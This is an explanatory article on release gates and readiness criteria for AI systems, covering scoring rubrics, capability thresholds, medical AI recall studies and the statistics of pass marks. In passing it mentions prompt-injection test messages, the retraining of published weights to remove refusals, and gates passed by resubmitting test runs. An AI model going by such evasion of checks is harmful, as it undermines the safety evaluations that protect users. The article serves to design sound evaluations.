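# Release gates for AI systems: documented readiness thresholds and informal sign-off

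## What is a release gate, and how does it differ from informal sign-off?

A release gate is a decision point that an AI system must pass before it moves to the next stage of use, training or funding. Someone compares the system's results with the requirements, then approves it, approves it with conditions, delays it or stops it. Space agencies, drug regulators and software companies used gates long before AI developers did, and the leading AI companies now publish their own rules for when they may release a model.

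The usual alternative is informal sign-off, in which someone approves the system on their own judgement, without criteria fixed beforehand or a record of how the system met them. The signer may know the system better than any checklist could describe it, and may well be right. But nobody can check afterwards what would have made the signer refuse, and often the signer couldn't say either.

### Where the idea comes from

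The name comes from product development. In the 1980s Robert Cooper developed the stage-gate model, which divides the path from idea to launch into stages, typically five, with a gate before each. In *The Stage‐Gate Idea to Launch System*, Cooper treats a gate as both a quality check and an investment decision. Managers review the work so far and decide whether to fund the next stage. Later stages cost more, so weak projects should be stopped early. KTN's *Stage-Gate*, a guide from a British innovation network, gives the example of a team that submits a market growth forecast and passes if the projected rate is at least 6%. Cooper credits the method with higher success rates, though this is its inventor's own assessment.

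In 1974, NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first scale of technology readiness levels, which measure how far along a technology is. The scale had seven levels. NASA says it formally defined the levels only in 1989 and expanded the scale to nine in the 1990s. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) describes all nine. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles; at level 6, a prototype has worked in a relevant environment; and at level 9, the actual system has flown a successful mission.

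These levels are a scale, though people sometimes talk about them as if they were gates. A radiator at level 6 stays at level 6 whether or not anyone agrees to fly it. A gate also needs a rule, for instance that no technology below level 6 may enter a mission's final design. The scale is still related to decisions about whether to proceed, since Mankins remarks that the demonstrations at levels 6 and 7 serve more to give managers confidence than to advance the research.

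Software companies adopted release gates to handle a large number of launches. According to *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, a few experienced engineers volunteered in the company's early years to advise teams that were about to launch, and wrote checklists based on past mistakes. In 2004 Google staffed a full-time team, which audited new products and signed off the launches it judged safe. Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, includes concrete items on load tests, spare capacity and what happens when a machine fails. In the talk *Reliable Launches at Scale*, Google engineer Kirsch (2017) credits the common checklist with making review results reproducible. The team of about five engineers handled over 1,500 launches in three and a half years. But Google admits that by 2009 the difficulty of launching a small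 new service there had become legendary.

### The six parts of a gate

A complete gate has a trigger, criteria, evidence, a release authority, a set of possible outcomes and a rule for exceptions. Many real gates lack one or two of these.

The trigger is the event that requires a system to go through the gate. Google counted any new code that made an externally visible change to an application as a launch, and sometimes had 70 launches a week. Features that needed no new server programs and raised traffic by less than 10% went through an almost trivial checklist, which was used for about 30% of reviews by 2008. The wording of the trigger matters because a change that doesn't count as a launch never reaches the gate. For AI systems, the difficult cases are changes around the model. For example, giving an approved model access to a payment system changes what it can do without changing the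 model itself.

Criteria are the properties that the system or its operators must show, and evidence is whatever shows them. Teams can easily substitute one for the other. *Five Fatal Assumptions* (2026), a paper on estimating the effort that AI projects need, separates the documents a team must produce at each checkpoint from the minimum evidence it must bring. At the evaluation checkpoint, for example, the team needs an automated test pipeline, which it can build before it has any results, and a baseline score with confidence intervals.

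A criterion also needs a pass mark. GitLab, a software company, publishes its procedure for checking AI models. It scores candidates on the correctness of their chat answers and code suggestions, among other things, but states no pass mark for quality, so its reviewers have to decide what is good enough when they see the scores.

The release authority is the person or body that makes the final decision. Under NASA's *NPR 7120.5*, the agency's rules for space flight projects, in the edition in effect until August 2026, every project had a named individual as "Decision Authority". Review boards and councils advised this person, who decided whether the project moved to its next phase. The responsible parties signed a memorandum recording the decision and its terms. At GitLab, the teams that validate models and the teams that build features share the decision, and the legal department gives or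 withholds its own approval.

Four outcomes are enough for most purposes: go, conditional go, hold and stop. The company that markets Stage-Gate, Cooper's method, uses go, kill, hold and "recycle", which means the team reworks the project and brings it back. NASA's systems engineering handbook has a version of conditional go in which the project proceeds with "liens", tasks it must clear within an agreed time.

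Two cases in *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) suggest that conditional outcomes matter a great deal for AI. A large public education system built one tool that estimates young children's body measurements from photographs and another that analyses their reading aloud for signs of learning risk. Both were technically promising, but neither got past a limited pilot. For the reading tool, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, a formal route for referring children to help, and a plan for changes of leadership, among other conditions. Legara and colleagues sort such gaps into those that must block deployment, those that should confine it to a pilot, and those that call only for monitoring.

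A waiver is a recorded decision to let a system through the gate even though it misses a criterion. The rule for exceptions specifies who may grant a waiver and what they must write down. For example, NASA required its larger projects to budget for a 70% chance of finishing on time and within cost. The Decision Authority could accept a lower chance, but had to justify it in the signed memorandum.

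Some criteria should allow no exceptions. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), which deals with military systems, accepts that commanders may urgently need a system that only partly meets a criterion, as long as they know about the shortfall and take steps to mitigate it. But it treats other shortfalls as show-stoppers. Similarly, GitLab can shorten its review of an open-source model to five days for urgent requests, but it still requires a legal review, and Legal may reject a model that passed every technical test.

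### Written criteria and binding criteria

Release processes vary in how fully an organisation has written down its criteria and, separately, in how binding those criteria are. A single scale from informal sign-off to a strict written gate therefore can't capture both differences.

Google's gradual rollouts follow written, binding rules. Its tools install new software on a few machines and monitor it for a set period. If the software crashes or malfunctions, the tools restore the old version automatically, so the decision doesn't depend on a person who could be persuaded to continue the release.

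The space shuttle Challenger is the standard example of a written rule that failed to constrain decisions. In 1985, after engineers found that hot gas had eroded a backup seal in a booster joint, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that Lawrence Mulloy, the manager of the booster project, had imposed the constraint and then waived it for six launches in a row. The senior officials who reviewed Challenger for flight in January 1986 knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. They followed the review procedure step by step, but the paperwork, several inches thick, did not mention the seal problem.

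AI has a milder and more common form of this. Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, complains that much AI governance consists of dashboards and audits that report on a model without controlling whether anyone deploys it. Alsayed runs a firm that sells assurance, which is a reason for some caution, but the distinction is real. A test is part of the gate only if it is a blocking evaluation, meaning that a failure stops the release rather than just appearing in a report.

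Unwritten criteria can also be binding. At one point, adding a question to Google's launch checklist required a vice president's approval. As far as Google's account goes, the vice president's judgement was the only criterion. The launch team later replaced it with written guidelines, one of which was that a past launch disaster should ideally justify each question. This gate applied to a checklist rather than a product, but many product launches work the same way, with one respected person able to block them.

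The remaining combination is neither written nor binding. For example, a team might post a demonstration in the office chat and ask for thoughts by Friday. If a colleague objects, the team can still ship without breaking a rule.

A demanding boss with no checklist may stop more bad releases than a long checklist that everyone has learned to waive, so a written gate is not necessarily a strict one. But a written rule leaves a record when someone waives it. The Commission could count six waivers because there had been a constraint to waive. If Mulloy had simply judged each launch acceptable, investigators would have had much less evidence to find.

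### Readiness thresholds and capability thresholds

Newcomers to the subject often confuse readiness thresholds with capability thresholds. A readiness threshold is a level that a system must reach in order to pass. For example, a bank might require its assistant to answer 95% of test questions correctly. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must strengthen safeguards before continuing. For example, a developer might decide in advance that once a model can guide a beginner through building a biological weapon, nobody may release it without strict filters and tighter security around the model.

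The word "capability" can cause confusion because it has a different meaning in readiness scoring than in AI developers' safety rules. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, Bousetouane (2026) uses it to mean ordinary competence, such as solving tasks and calling tools, and argues that this is not the same as "readiness". A competent agent may still be unfit for release because nobody monitors it or can roll it back. Bousetouane proposes a scoring scheme with a readiness threshold for capability, which blocks a release outright if the agent has too little capability for the risk of its job. The scheme's software comes from ProofAgent.ai, a company with which Bousetouane is affiliated. In AI developers' safety rules, a capability threshold marks the point at which a system has too much of a dangerous ability.

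Rushed testing can make a model perform below its real ability. On a readiness test, this produces a false fail and delays a sound system. On a test for dangerous capability, it produces a false pass, and a dangerous system is released without the safeguards it needed. A developer testing for dangerous capability therefore has to try hard to bring out the model's full ability, but has a commercial reason not to.

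Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the safeguards required at that threshold become readiness criteria for the release gate, and the developer must show that they work before releasing the model.

### What counts as release

"Release" can mean at least four things for an AI model. The developer's own staff may use it. A small group of outsiders may get limited access, often under contract. At general availability, anyone who accepts the terms can use the model on the developer's servers. Or the developer may publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it themselves.

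A gate that applies only to the public launch doesn't cover internal use, which is easy to forget. Employees may give a new model real work and access to the company's code weeks before a customer sees it.

The four differ mainly in how much the developer can take back. Google's launch team faced a smaller version of this problem with Android phones. Its engineers could fix a bug in Gmail within hours or days by sending new code to people's browsers. They could not do that with software on a phone, so the reviewers brought in mobile experts to work out which checklist questions still applied and where they needed new ones. Published weights are harder to correct, because a phone maker can at least offer an update, while a developer cannot recall a file that strangers have copied. Filters and monitoring on the developer's servers do not cover downloaded copies, and anyone with modest skill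 can retrain a downloaded model to drop its refusals.

In a staged release, a developer opens a system to a small group and widens access as evidence comes in. This depends on being able to restrict access again, so it suits internal use, limited access and general availability. A developer can learn a good deal by running a model on its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights, but publication cannot be reversed. At the gate before publication, the developer therefore has to answer questions that it could leave to monitoring if it were only hosting the model.

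### One model, two approvals

Suppose a phone company wants a model to answer customers' billing questions and issue refunds of up to $50.

In an informal sign-off, the team might show the model to the head of customer service, who types in ten questions and likes the answers. Someone asks about refunds, and an engineer says the team has tested them. That evening the head of customer service writes, "Looks great, go Monday." Three weeks later the company discovers that customers have been getting refunds by quoting a policy that doesn't exist. Nobody can establish what the team tested, how many wrong refunds would have been too many, or whose job it was to switch the model off.

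In the other version the same person decides, at a written gate. The two approvals leave these records:

| Part of the gate | Record of the informal approval | Record of the written gate |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A calendar entry for the demonstration | The model can move money, so company rules require a review |
| Criteria | None | At least 95% correct on 500 past billing questions; no wrong refunds in 200 attempts to trick the model; staff can switch it off within 10 minutes |
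| Evidence | None; one engineer's spoken assurance | 482 of 500 correct (96.4%); 3 wrong refunds in 200 attempts; 6 minutes in a drill |
| Release authority | The sender's name on a message | Head of customer service, by signature |
| Outcome | "Go Monday" | Conditional go: billing questions only, for 5% of customers; refunds stay off until a new test shows none wrong |
| Exceptions | None | The head may waive the accuracy criterion in writing for 30 days; nobody may waive the refund criterion |

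The written gate caught the refund problem because someone had thought to test for it. Without that test, the model would have passed and the company would have had the same trouble, even though its release decision was better documented. The gate also still required judgement. Someone had to choose 95% over 98% and decide which 500 questions were a fair sample, but they made those choices before seeing the score.

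## What does an AI system have to show before release?

*Five Fatal Assumptions* describes what happens when a team settles too few of its criteria in advance. The model reaches its accuracy target, but then the legal department rejects it for making things up too often, or an ethics audit finds bias. A project that seemed finished now needs a lot more work. If the legal department had set its limit at the start, the team could have worked towards it.

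*Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) points out that a machine learning system can fail some of its tests and still be good enough to use, whereas ordinary software has to pass every test in its suite. Somebody therefore has to define "good enough" for each property that matters.

### Seven families of criteria

These properties fall roughly into seven families. The table gives examples for an imaginary assistant that drafts a hospital's replies to messages from patients. Two reviewers with the same evidence should agree on whether the assistant meets a criterion in the middle column, but they could disagree at length about one in the right-hand column.

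| Family | Reviewers can check this | Too vague to check |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Clinicians find no factual error in at least 475 of 500 drafts | "Writes high-quality replies" |
| Safety and misuse | All 300 test messages that describe an emergency get a reply directing the patient to emergency care; 200 requests for help misusing prescription drugs get none | "Behaves responsibly" |
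| Data quality | Every training record has a documented source and legal basis | "Uses good data" |
| Behaviour across groups | The error rate is below 5% in each of six languages and four age bands | "Works fairly for everyone" |
| Security | None of 200 messages with hidden instructions makes it reveal another patient's record | "Follows best practice" |
| Operation | A named owner restored the previous version within 10 minutes in a drill this quarter | "Has appropriate monitoring" |
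| Readiness of the people using it | Every clinician on the rota caught at least 8 of 10 planted errors | "Staff are comfortable with the tool" |

Measured task performance depends heavily on which errors the test counts. Haimovich and Fazel (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, note that one wrong medication dose may matter more than several harmless word substitutions in a dictated note. A hospital that looks only at the overall error rate could therefore pick the more dangerous of two tools. A tool can also do its task well without helping patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* makes this complaint about the US market, where most AI devices need only be substantially equivalent to an existing device.

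The team should also test the whole system, not just the model inside it. Bousetouane tested AI agents in 10,000 adversarial exchanges in healthcare and finance. Agents built on a mid-sized model with thorough instructions and guardrails failed in 0.5% of exchanges, while agents built on a newer, stronger model with weak instructions failed in 49%.

A team has to decide in advance how serious each safety or security violation is. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a design for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, has rules that scan for personal data, leaked passwords and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model reads). Each rule specifies whether to block, warn or log. A second language model scores the quality of the answers. If its output is garbled, the measurement counts as failed and a person reviews the case.

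Some data checks are simple enough to run on every new batch. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a guide based on practice at Google, suggests writing down what the data should look like, for instance that an adult is between one and ten feet tall, and having a computer flag anything else. Other checks take more work, such as confirming that when a user asks for deletion, their data is removed from the training set and from any model that learned from it.

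An overall figure can hide a large drop in accuracy for one group. Breck and colleagues imagine an update that raises accuracy by 1% worldwide but lowers it by 50% in one country. They suggest setting a fixed limit for each group, such as an error rate below 5%, and limiting how much the rate may change from the previous version. But a buyer may not have the figures to check such limits. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* examined devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Fewer than a third of their clinical studies included data by sex, and only a quarter looked at age groups.

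Operational criteria cover what happens after release. Haimovich and Fazel want hospitals to decide, before adopting a tool, what would lead them to expand or withdraw it. For scheduling software, they recommend starting in shadow mode, in which the system makes suggestions but nobody acts on them. Breck and colleagues advise operators to practise rolling back a model during normal operation, because they will have to do it quickly in an emergency.

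*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* warns that soldiers may trust an AI system blindly or ignore its good advice, and suggests exercises in which operators demonstrate that they can use it correctly. A survey showing that staff like the tool wouldn't show whether their trust in it is justified or blind.

### Google's ML Test Score

The ML Test Score has 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. Breck and colleagues had in mind systems that retrain constantly on new data, such as those that predict which advertisements people will click. One model test compares the system with a much simpler one to see whether the simpler one does as well. One infrastructure test calls for a small release gate, an automatic check that each newly trained model must pass before it reaches users.

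A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and circulating the results, or a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. Each section is worth up to seven points. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals, so a team with 6, 5, 5.5 and 1 scores 1.

Breck and colleagues describe a system that scores zero as a research project. A score above zero and up to 1 suggests that the system may have serious gaps in reliability, and a score above 2 means it is reasonably tested. They consider testing that scores above 3 strong enough for mission-critical systems, and testing that scores above 5 exceptional.

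A team earns points for running a test, whatever the result. Breck and colleagues expect teams to fix what fails, but the score measures only how thoroughly a team tests its system, so a poor system could still score well. Taking the minimum prevents trade-offs only between sections. Within a section every test is worth the same, so a team can skip the rollback test and recover the point elsewhere in infrastructure. A system with half the available points in each section would count as fit for mission-critical work, regardless of which tests earned them.

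The interviews behind the rubric are more persuasive than the arithmetic. Breck and colleagues reviewed it with 36 teams at Google and found no test that more than 80% of them had implemented. One team discovered that a thousand-line file of untested code created the inputs to its model. Another realised that it could not tell if its worldwide service performed badly in a single country. A third was confident that its speech system could not be biased because it only processed sound waves. When the interviewers asked about African American Vernacular English, the team agreed, after a long pause, that it had work to do.

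The interviews also showed that teams ran the tests that were easy to run. Many tried new models on a small share of traffic first, usually because their release tools made it simple. One team without such tools had done this once and found it so painful that it swore never to repeat it. Few teams checked whether a model received the same input values in use as in training, although such mismatches had caused trouble across many products.

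Google set the score bands by comparing them with people's general impressions of its internal systems. Breck and colleagues do not report whether low-scoring systems later failed more often.

### Averages and minimums

They chose the minimum score rather than the average because they thought all four sections mattered. Suppose a system scores 9 out of 10 for accuracy, 9 for data quality, 9 for security and 1 for the operators' ability to switch it off. The average is 7, which would pass many gates, but the minimum is 1. Averaging lets extra accuracy offset a missing off switch, even though operators need the switch for when the system is wrong.

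Averages can also mislead when a result is missing. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), a scoring tool for applications built on language models, uses a weighted average that leaves out any measure a run lacks. The tool lists the gaps next to the score, but the team behind the system above could still raise its average from 7 to 9 by never testing the off switch. Policy compliance is the one property the tool handles differently, since a run that violates policy cannot pass, whatever its average.

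*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for high-risk uses, requiring each of five scores to reach its own threshold. Where human safety is at stake, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also reach that threshold, to allow for sampling error. Saparning would permit weighted averages only for low-risk administrative uses. The formula needs correcting because it defines the risk score as expected harm but requires that score to be high. Nobody has yet tried the scheme on real releases.

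A minimum rule also has drawbacks. Breck and colleagues concede that work on any section but the weakest leaves the final score unchanged, which may discourage the people doing it. The rule also lets any one criterion block a release, even a badly designed one. If a gate has ten independent criteria and each has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound system, the gate will stop that system about 40% of the time, and adding criteria raises that rate.

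Strict rules can also hide differences between systems. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of AI coding agents, reports that four of the models tested earned full marks in only 1.0% to 3.8% of runs, so scoring by full marks alone would make them look almost the same. The test therefore gives partial credit, but breaking certain rules sets the score to zero, and missing an essential property caps it, for example at 0.60.

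### Hard blocks and readiness bands

Bousetouane's index for AI agents also combines an average with a cap. It scores an agent from 0 to 100 on its behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and tools, its compliance evidence and the organisation's control over it. With equal weights, the raw score is the geometric mean, the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together:

$$\text{raw score} = (E \times Q \times C \times G)^{1/4}$$

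A low score pulls down a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. Scores of 90, 90, 90 and 10 have an average of 70 but a geometric mean of 52. High scores can still partly offset a low one, however. If the last score is 30 instead of 10, the geometric mean is 68, which is above the index's minimum of 65 for a favourable review.

For this reason the index has hard-block rules, which name defects that no other strength can offset. They include a prohibited use, a critical safety failure, a breach of the limits on tools and missing compliance evidence that the rules make mandatory. Any of them caps the final score at 64. The result then falls into one of four readiness bands:

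- "Blocked" means that a hard-block rule applies.
- "Not ready" means a score below 65.
- "Ready with caveats" covers scores from 65 up to 85, and the agent may need restrictions or extra monitoring.
- "Ready" means 85 or more.

If a whole dimension lacks evidence, the index blocks the release until the team supplies that evidence, so a team gains nothing by skipping tests. The report also shows the score before the cap, so a team whose agent is blocked can see whether its next version is improving.

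Bousetouane tested the index on 12 agents, scoring each on 25 exchanges and then judging whether it passed or failed on 10 others. Eight of the 12 failed. If one failing and one passing agent are picked at random, the failing one has the lower score 98% of the time, counting a tie as half.

The published scores are less reassuring than that figure. Two of the three agents rated "ready with caveats" failed. Both ran on the weakest model, but the hard block for insufficient capability did not stop either of them. All six blocked agents already had raw scores below 57, so the cap never changed a score and the experiment could not show whether hard blocks help. Some of the paper's comparisons also don't match its table. It gives a figure of 80% for the behaviour score alone, but in the table that score separates every failing agent from every passing one.

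Two of the agents show what the choice of rule can do:

| | Four scores | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Minimum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare agent, weak model | 52, 92, 92, 93 | 82.3 | 80 | 52 | Fail |
| Finance agent, mid-sized model | 96, 72, 75, 79 | 80.5 | 80 | 72 | Pass |

The ordinary average ranks the failing agent above the passing one, the geometric mean ties them, and the minimum ranks the failing agent lower. The minimum also separates all eight failures from all four passes. Twelve agents are too few to establish which measure works best, especially as the same software produced both the scores and the outcomes.

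### Readiness levels for machine learning and military AI

The instruments so far score a system that is close to release. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts NASA's readiness levels to follow an AI project from its first idea. It sets out ten levels, from 0 to 9, with a review at each. At level 0 the only reviewer is the head of the research team, and there may be no data yet. By level 4 the team needs real, representative data. At level 5 researchers hand the project over to product staff, and Lavin and colleagues think this level should be hard to pass because it commits the organisation to much more spending. At level 6 the reviewers must check compliance with regulations. The decision on whether to deploy comes at the end of level 8, when a panel representing everyone with a stake in the system goes through each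 requirement and the evidence for it.

Two of Lavin and colleagues' rules are useful for any gate. A system is only as ready as its least ready part, so a mature product with an experimental model inside it counts as experimental. And once a system is in use, any change to a component sends it back to level 7, where engineers test how the parts work together, or to an earlier level. Lavin and colleagues call the approach proven, but they support it only by describing projects that used it, without comparing them to projects that didn't.

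In military AI, *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* argues that the ordinary scale gives false comfort. A prototype can reach level 7 by working in an operational setting and then fail on inputs unlike its training data. The paper adds five criteria, and a system has to meet a minimum standard on each:

- Alignment: the system stays within its commanders' aims and the rules of engagement.
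- Justified confidence: test results support the trust placed in it.
- Governance: someone oversees the system and can shut it down.
- Data readiness: the data cover the conditions of the mission. A drone that learned only from summer images would score poorly for winter operations.
- Human readiness: operators know how to use the system and when to doubt it.

The framework is a proposal, and the paper gives no numerical thresholds for most of it. The gap it describes can still be large. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, report case studies in which commercially mature systems at level 9 on NASA's scale scored as low as level 1 on a closely related military scale. These results show how differently the two scales measure readiness, but not which one better predicts failure in the field.

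Many such scales now exist. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) lists separate ones for algorithms, data, human readiness, manufacturing and commercialisation, among others. Vasquez and colleagues merge three AI scales into one with nine levels. They cap a project's level if its description reveals a serious gap, such as doubt about whether the team may legally use its data, but apply no cap if the description doesn't mention the subject. This is reasonable for classifying projects from written summaries, which is their purpose, and they tried it on graduate theses. At a release gate, the same rule would favour a team that said nothing about its data over one that disclosed a problem.

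### A checklist from an NHS hospital

In *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, Adesuyi, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a checklist from recurring problems in two AI projects at George Eliot Hospital NHS Trust in Nuneaton, England, turning each problem into a requirement. The trust had introduced a system that detects fractures and was at an early stage with another that helps read prostate scans.

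For example, staff had no clear procedure for cases where a clinician and the fracture system disagreed, so the checklist requires one. Confidence in the system varied between shifts, so staff must complete training for their roles before launch. Neither project had specified when to suspend the AI, so the checklist requires rules for this in advance. The finished checklist has 46 items in eight domains.

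CHAI (2025), a coalition of health organisations, instead used a survey to build its checklist for health AI and kept the items that respondents thought extremely important. A survey can draw on experience from many places. The Nuneaton method ties each item to an actual event, but it can't reveal a problem the hospital has not yet had.

Adesuyi and colleagues then applied the checklist to the same two projects in their state at launch or at the start of the pilot. They scored each item 1 if present, 0.5 if partly present and 0 if absent.

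| Domain | Fracture system | Prostate system |
|---|---|---|
| Use-case definition | 86% | 71% |
| Clinical safety and accountability | 86% | 71% |
| Local validation and performance | 67% | 50% |
| Workforce readiness | 60% | 40% |
| Operational and technical integration | 80% | 60% |
| Information governance and ethics | 100% | 100% |
| Procurement, liability and financial risk | 80% | 80% |
| Monitoring, evaluation and stop rules | 40% | 20% |

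Over all 46 items, the fracture system scored 76% and the prostate system 63%. Averaging again makes both projects look more ready than they were. The hospital had fully dealt with information governance but had done much less to establish how it would notice a failing system or when it would turn one off. Staff worked out the monitoring arrangements as problems arose.

The researchers wrote the checklist from the gaps in those two projects, so the exercise was almost certain to find gaps. They call this circularity their most important limitation. People familiar with the projects did the scoring, with no independent raters, and both projects involved medical imaging. The result shows that staff recognise their own problems in the checklist, but it can't show whether a project with a low score is more likely to run into trouble.

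Adesuyi and colleagues therefore don't set a pass mark and leave the final decision to the hospital's existing committees. They also worry that overworked staff will see the checklist as one more form, so they would have it point to evidence in documents the hospital already produces and perhaps offer a shorter version for low-risk tools. They plan to test the checklist at other NHS trusts with independent raters and see whether the gaps it finds predict later problems.

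### Do the criteria predict what happens later?

No one has yet tested any of these instruments against failures in ordinary use. Bousetouane's index comes closest, but its outcomes come from its own test software. There is better evidence on one criterion, whether a medical device was studied clinically before it reached the market.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices with the agency's recall records. Sixty devices had been recalled at least once, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjustment for manufacturer type, medical specialty and period of clearance.

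In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar raw difference among 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But much of the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other device features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost entirely. Both teams used FDA device lists from 2024, so the second study is closer to a reanalysis of much the same devices than to an independent confirmation.

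Recalls are also an imperfect measure of failure, since a widely sold device gives users more chances to find a fault. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, devices from publicly traded manufacturers had 5.9 times the odds of recall, a stronger association than the one for devices lacking validation. They suggest that investor pressure may rush products to market. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more devices and keep better track of complaints.

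## How does a test result become a pass or a fail?

A test score is an estimate. A team can test an assistant on a few hundred questions, but customers may ask it millions, and its success rate in the test will differ somewhat from its rate in use. Pass-or-fail decisions based on test scores will therefore sometimes be wrong, even if everyone follows the procedure.

### False passes and false fails

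A gate can pass a system that does not meet the standard (a false pass) or fail one that does (a false fail). A fault can go undetected because nobody designed the test to look for it, as happened with an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Chance alone can also produce either error.

A gate might test each assistant on 200 questions and require 180 correct answers, or 90%. An assistant that would get 88% right over the long run should fail, and one that would get 92% right should pass. The table shows how often the test gives each one the wrong result.

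| Questions | Pass mark | Chance that the 88% assistant passes | Chance that the 92% assistant fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 (90%) | 23% | 12% |
| 200 | 186 (93%) | 1.5% | 64% |
| 800 | 720 (90%) | 4% | 2% |

Raising the pass mark to 186 almost eliminates false passes, but it also makes the better assistant fail nearly two-thirds of the time. Lowering the mark would have the opposite effect. The team needs more questions to reduce both errors.

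The right pass mark depends on which mistake would do more harm. Failing a sound billing assistant sets the company back a few weeks, while passing an unsound one may mean customers get wrong bills for months before anyone notices.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a model passes 182 of 200 cases and the threshold is 90%. Its score is 91%, so it passes on a simple comparison. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 86% to 94%. The true rate could be on either side of the threshold, so the team can't tell from this result whether the model meets it. If the score stayed at 91%, the team would need about 3,500 cases for the whole interval to lie above 90%.

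The phone company's assistant has the same problem. It answered 482 of 500 billing questions correctly. Its score of 96.4% is above the 95% criterion, but the interval extends below it, from 94.4% to 97.7%.

Rare failures need a different calculation. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, a team needs about 300 trials without a failure. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of $n$ successful trials in a row would be $0.99^n$, which drops below 5% at 299 trials. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives approximately the number of trials needed, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the team needs 473 trials in total, with no other failure, to show that the rate is below 1%.

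The phone company asked for zero wrong refunds in 200 attempts, but even that result would show only that the rate of wrong refunds was below about 1.5%.

These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question give much less evidence than 300 different questions. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which describes a method for testing AI agents, warns that when a model is tested over the internet, the provider may update it partway through the test. The provider may also return stored answers to repeated inputs, which makes the model look more consistent than it is.

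The marking can also be wrong, and a larger sample doesn't correct that. If a judge accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones, a system that is right 80% of the time will score about 90%. Many teams use a language model as the judge. *AGO AI Quality Gate* tested how well two such judges could spot claims that the source documents did not support, using 1,200 answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the cheaper model, GPT-4.1 nano, scored 0.60. Its output didn't reveal the problem, because it was always in the right format and came with plausible explanations. GPT-4o scored 0.78 overall but only 0.62 on legal contracts. Both are old models now, but a team with a newer judge still has to check it against human labels on its own kind of material. The paper recommends at least 100 labelled cases before a judge's scores are used to block a release.

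### Testing again until the system passes

A model that fails 2% of the time has a 13% chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure ($0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$). A gate that requires a clean run of 100 will therefore pass this model about one time in eight. If the team may submit it again after a failure, the chance of at least one clean run in five independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1326)^5 \approx 0.51$$

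With ten attempts, the chance of at least one passing run is 76%. A team can therefore pass by rerunning the test and submitting the good run, without improving the model or falsifying anything.

A gate that judges each attempt separately is therefore more likely to give a false pass the more attempts it allows. The simplest remedy is to keep every result for the same version and judge them together. Five runs of this model would produce about ten failures in 500 trials, so a reviewer who saw them all would not mistake it for a model that never fails. Alternatively, the organisation can limit the number of attempts and make each one harder. To allow five attempts and keep the overall chance of a false pass at 13%, it would need to require 177 trials without a failure in each attempt, instead of 100.

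If the team has changed the model, it is fair to start the test again, since the old results come from a different system. The new test should use new cases, because a team that has seen which questions the model failed may have fixed its answers to those questions and little else.

Sequential testing, a method developed by the statistician Abraham Wald and used by Bhardwaj, is a legitimate way to look at results as they come in. The tester updates a running total after every trial and stops when it crosses an upper or lower limit. This differs from resubmission because the tester sets both limits beforehand and every failure stays in the total. In an example that distinguishes a 90% pass rate from an 80% one, Bhardwaj estimates that a sound agent would need 52 trials on average, compared with 109 in a test of fixed size. The 109 seems to be an error, since the paper's own formula gives 190.

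False fails become more likely as a gate adds criteria. Bhardwaj limits them with the Holm–Bonferroni method, a standard correction that requires stronger evidence before any one scenario counts as a failure. The correction also makes a real fault in a single scenario harder to detect.

### Rules with a third outcome

A result such as 182 out of 200 doesn't justify a confident pass or a confident fail, and some gates have a third outcome for it. In Bhardwaj's rule, $\theta$ is the required pass rate, and $L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper ends of the confidence interval:

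$$
\text{verdict} =
\begin{cases}
\text{pass} & \text{if } L \ge \theta \\
\text{fail} & \text{if } U < \theta \\
\text{inconclusive} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

With 200 cases and a threshold of 90%, a system passes if it gets 189 or more right and fails if it gets 171 or fewer. Anything in between is inconclusive. This rule protects well against false passes, but the 88% and 92% assistants from the first table would each get an inconclusive result more than 80% of the time.

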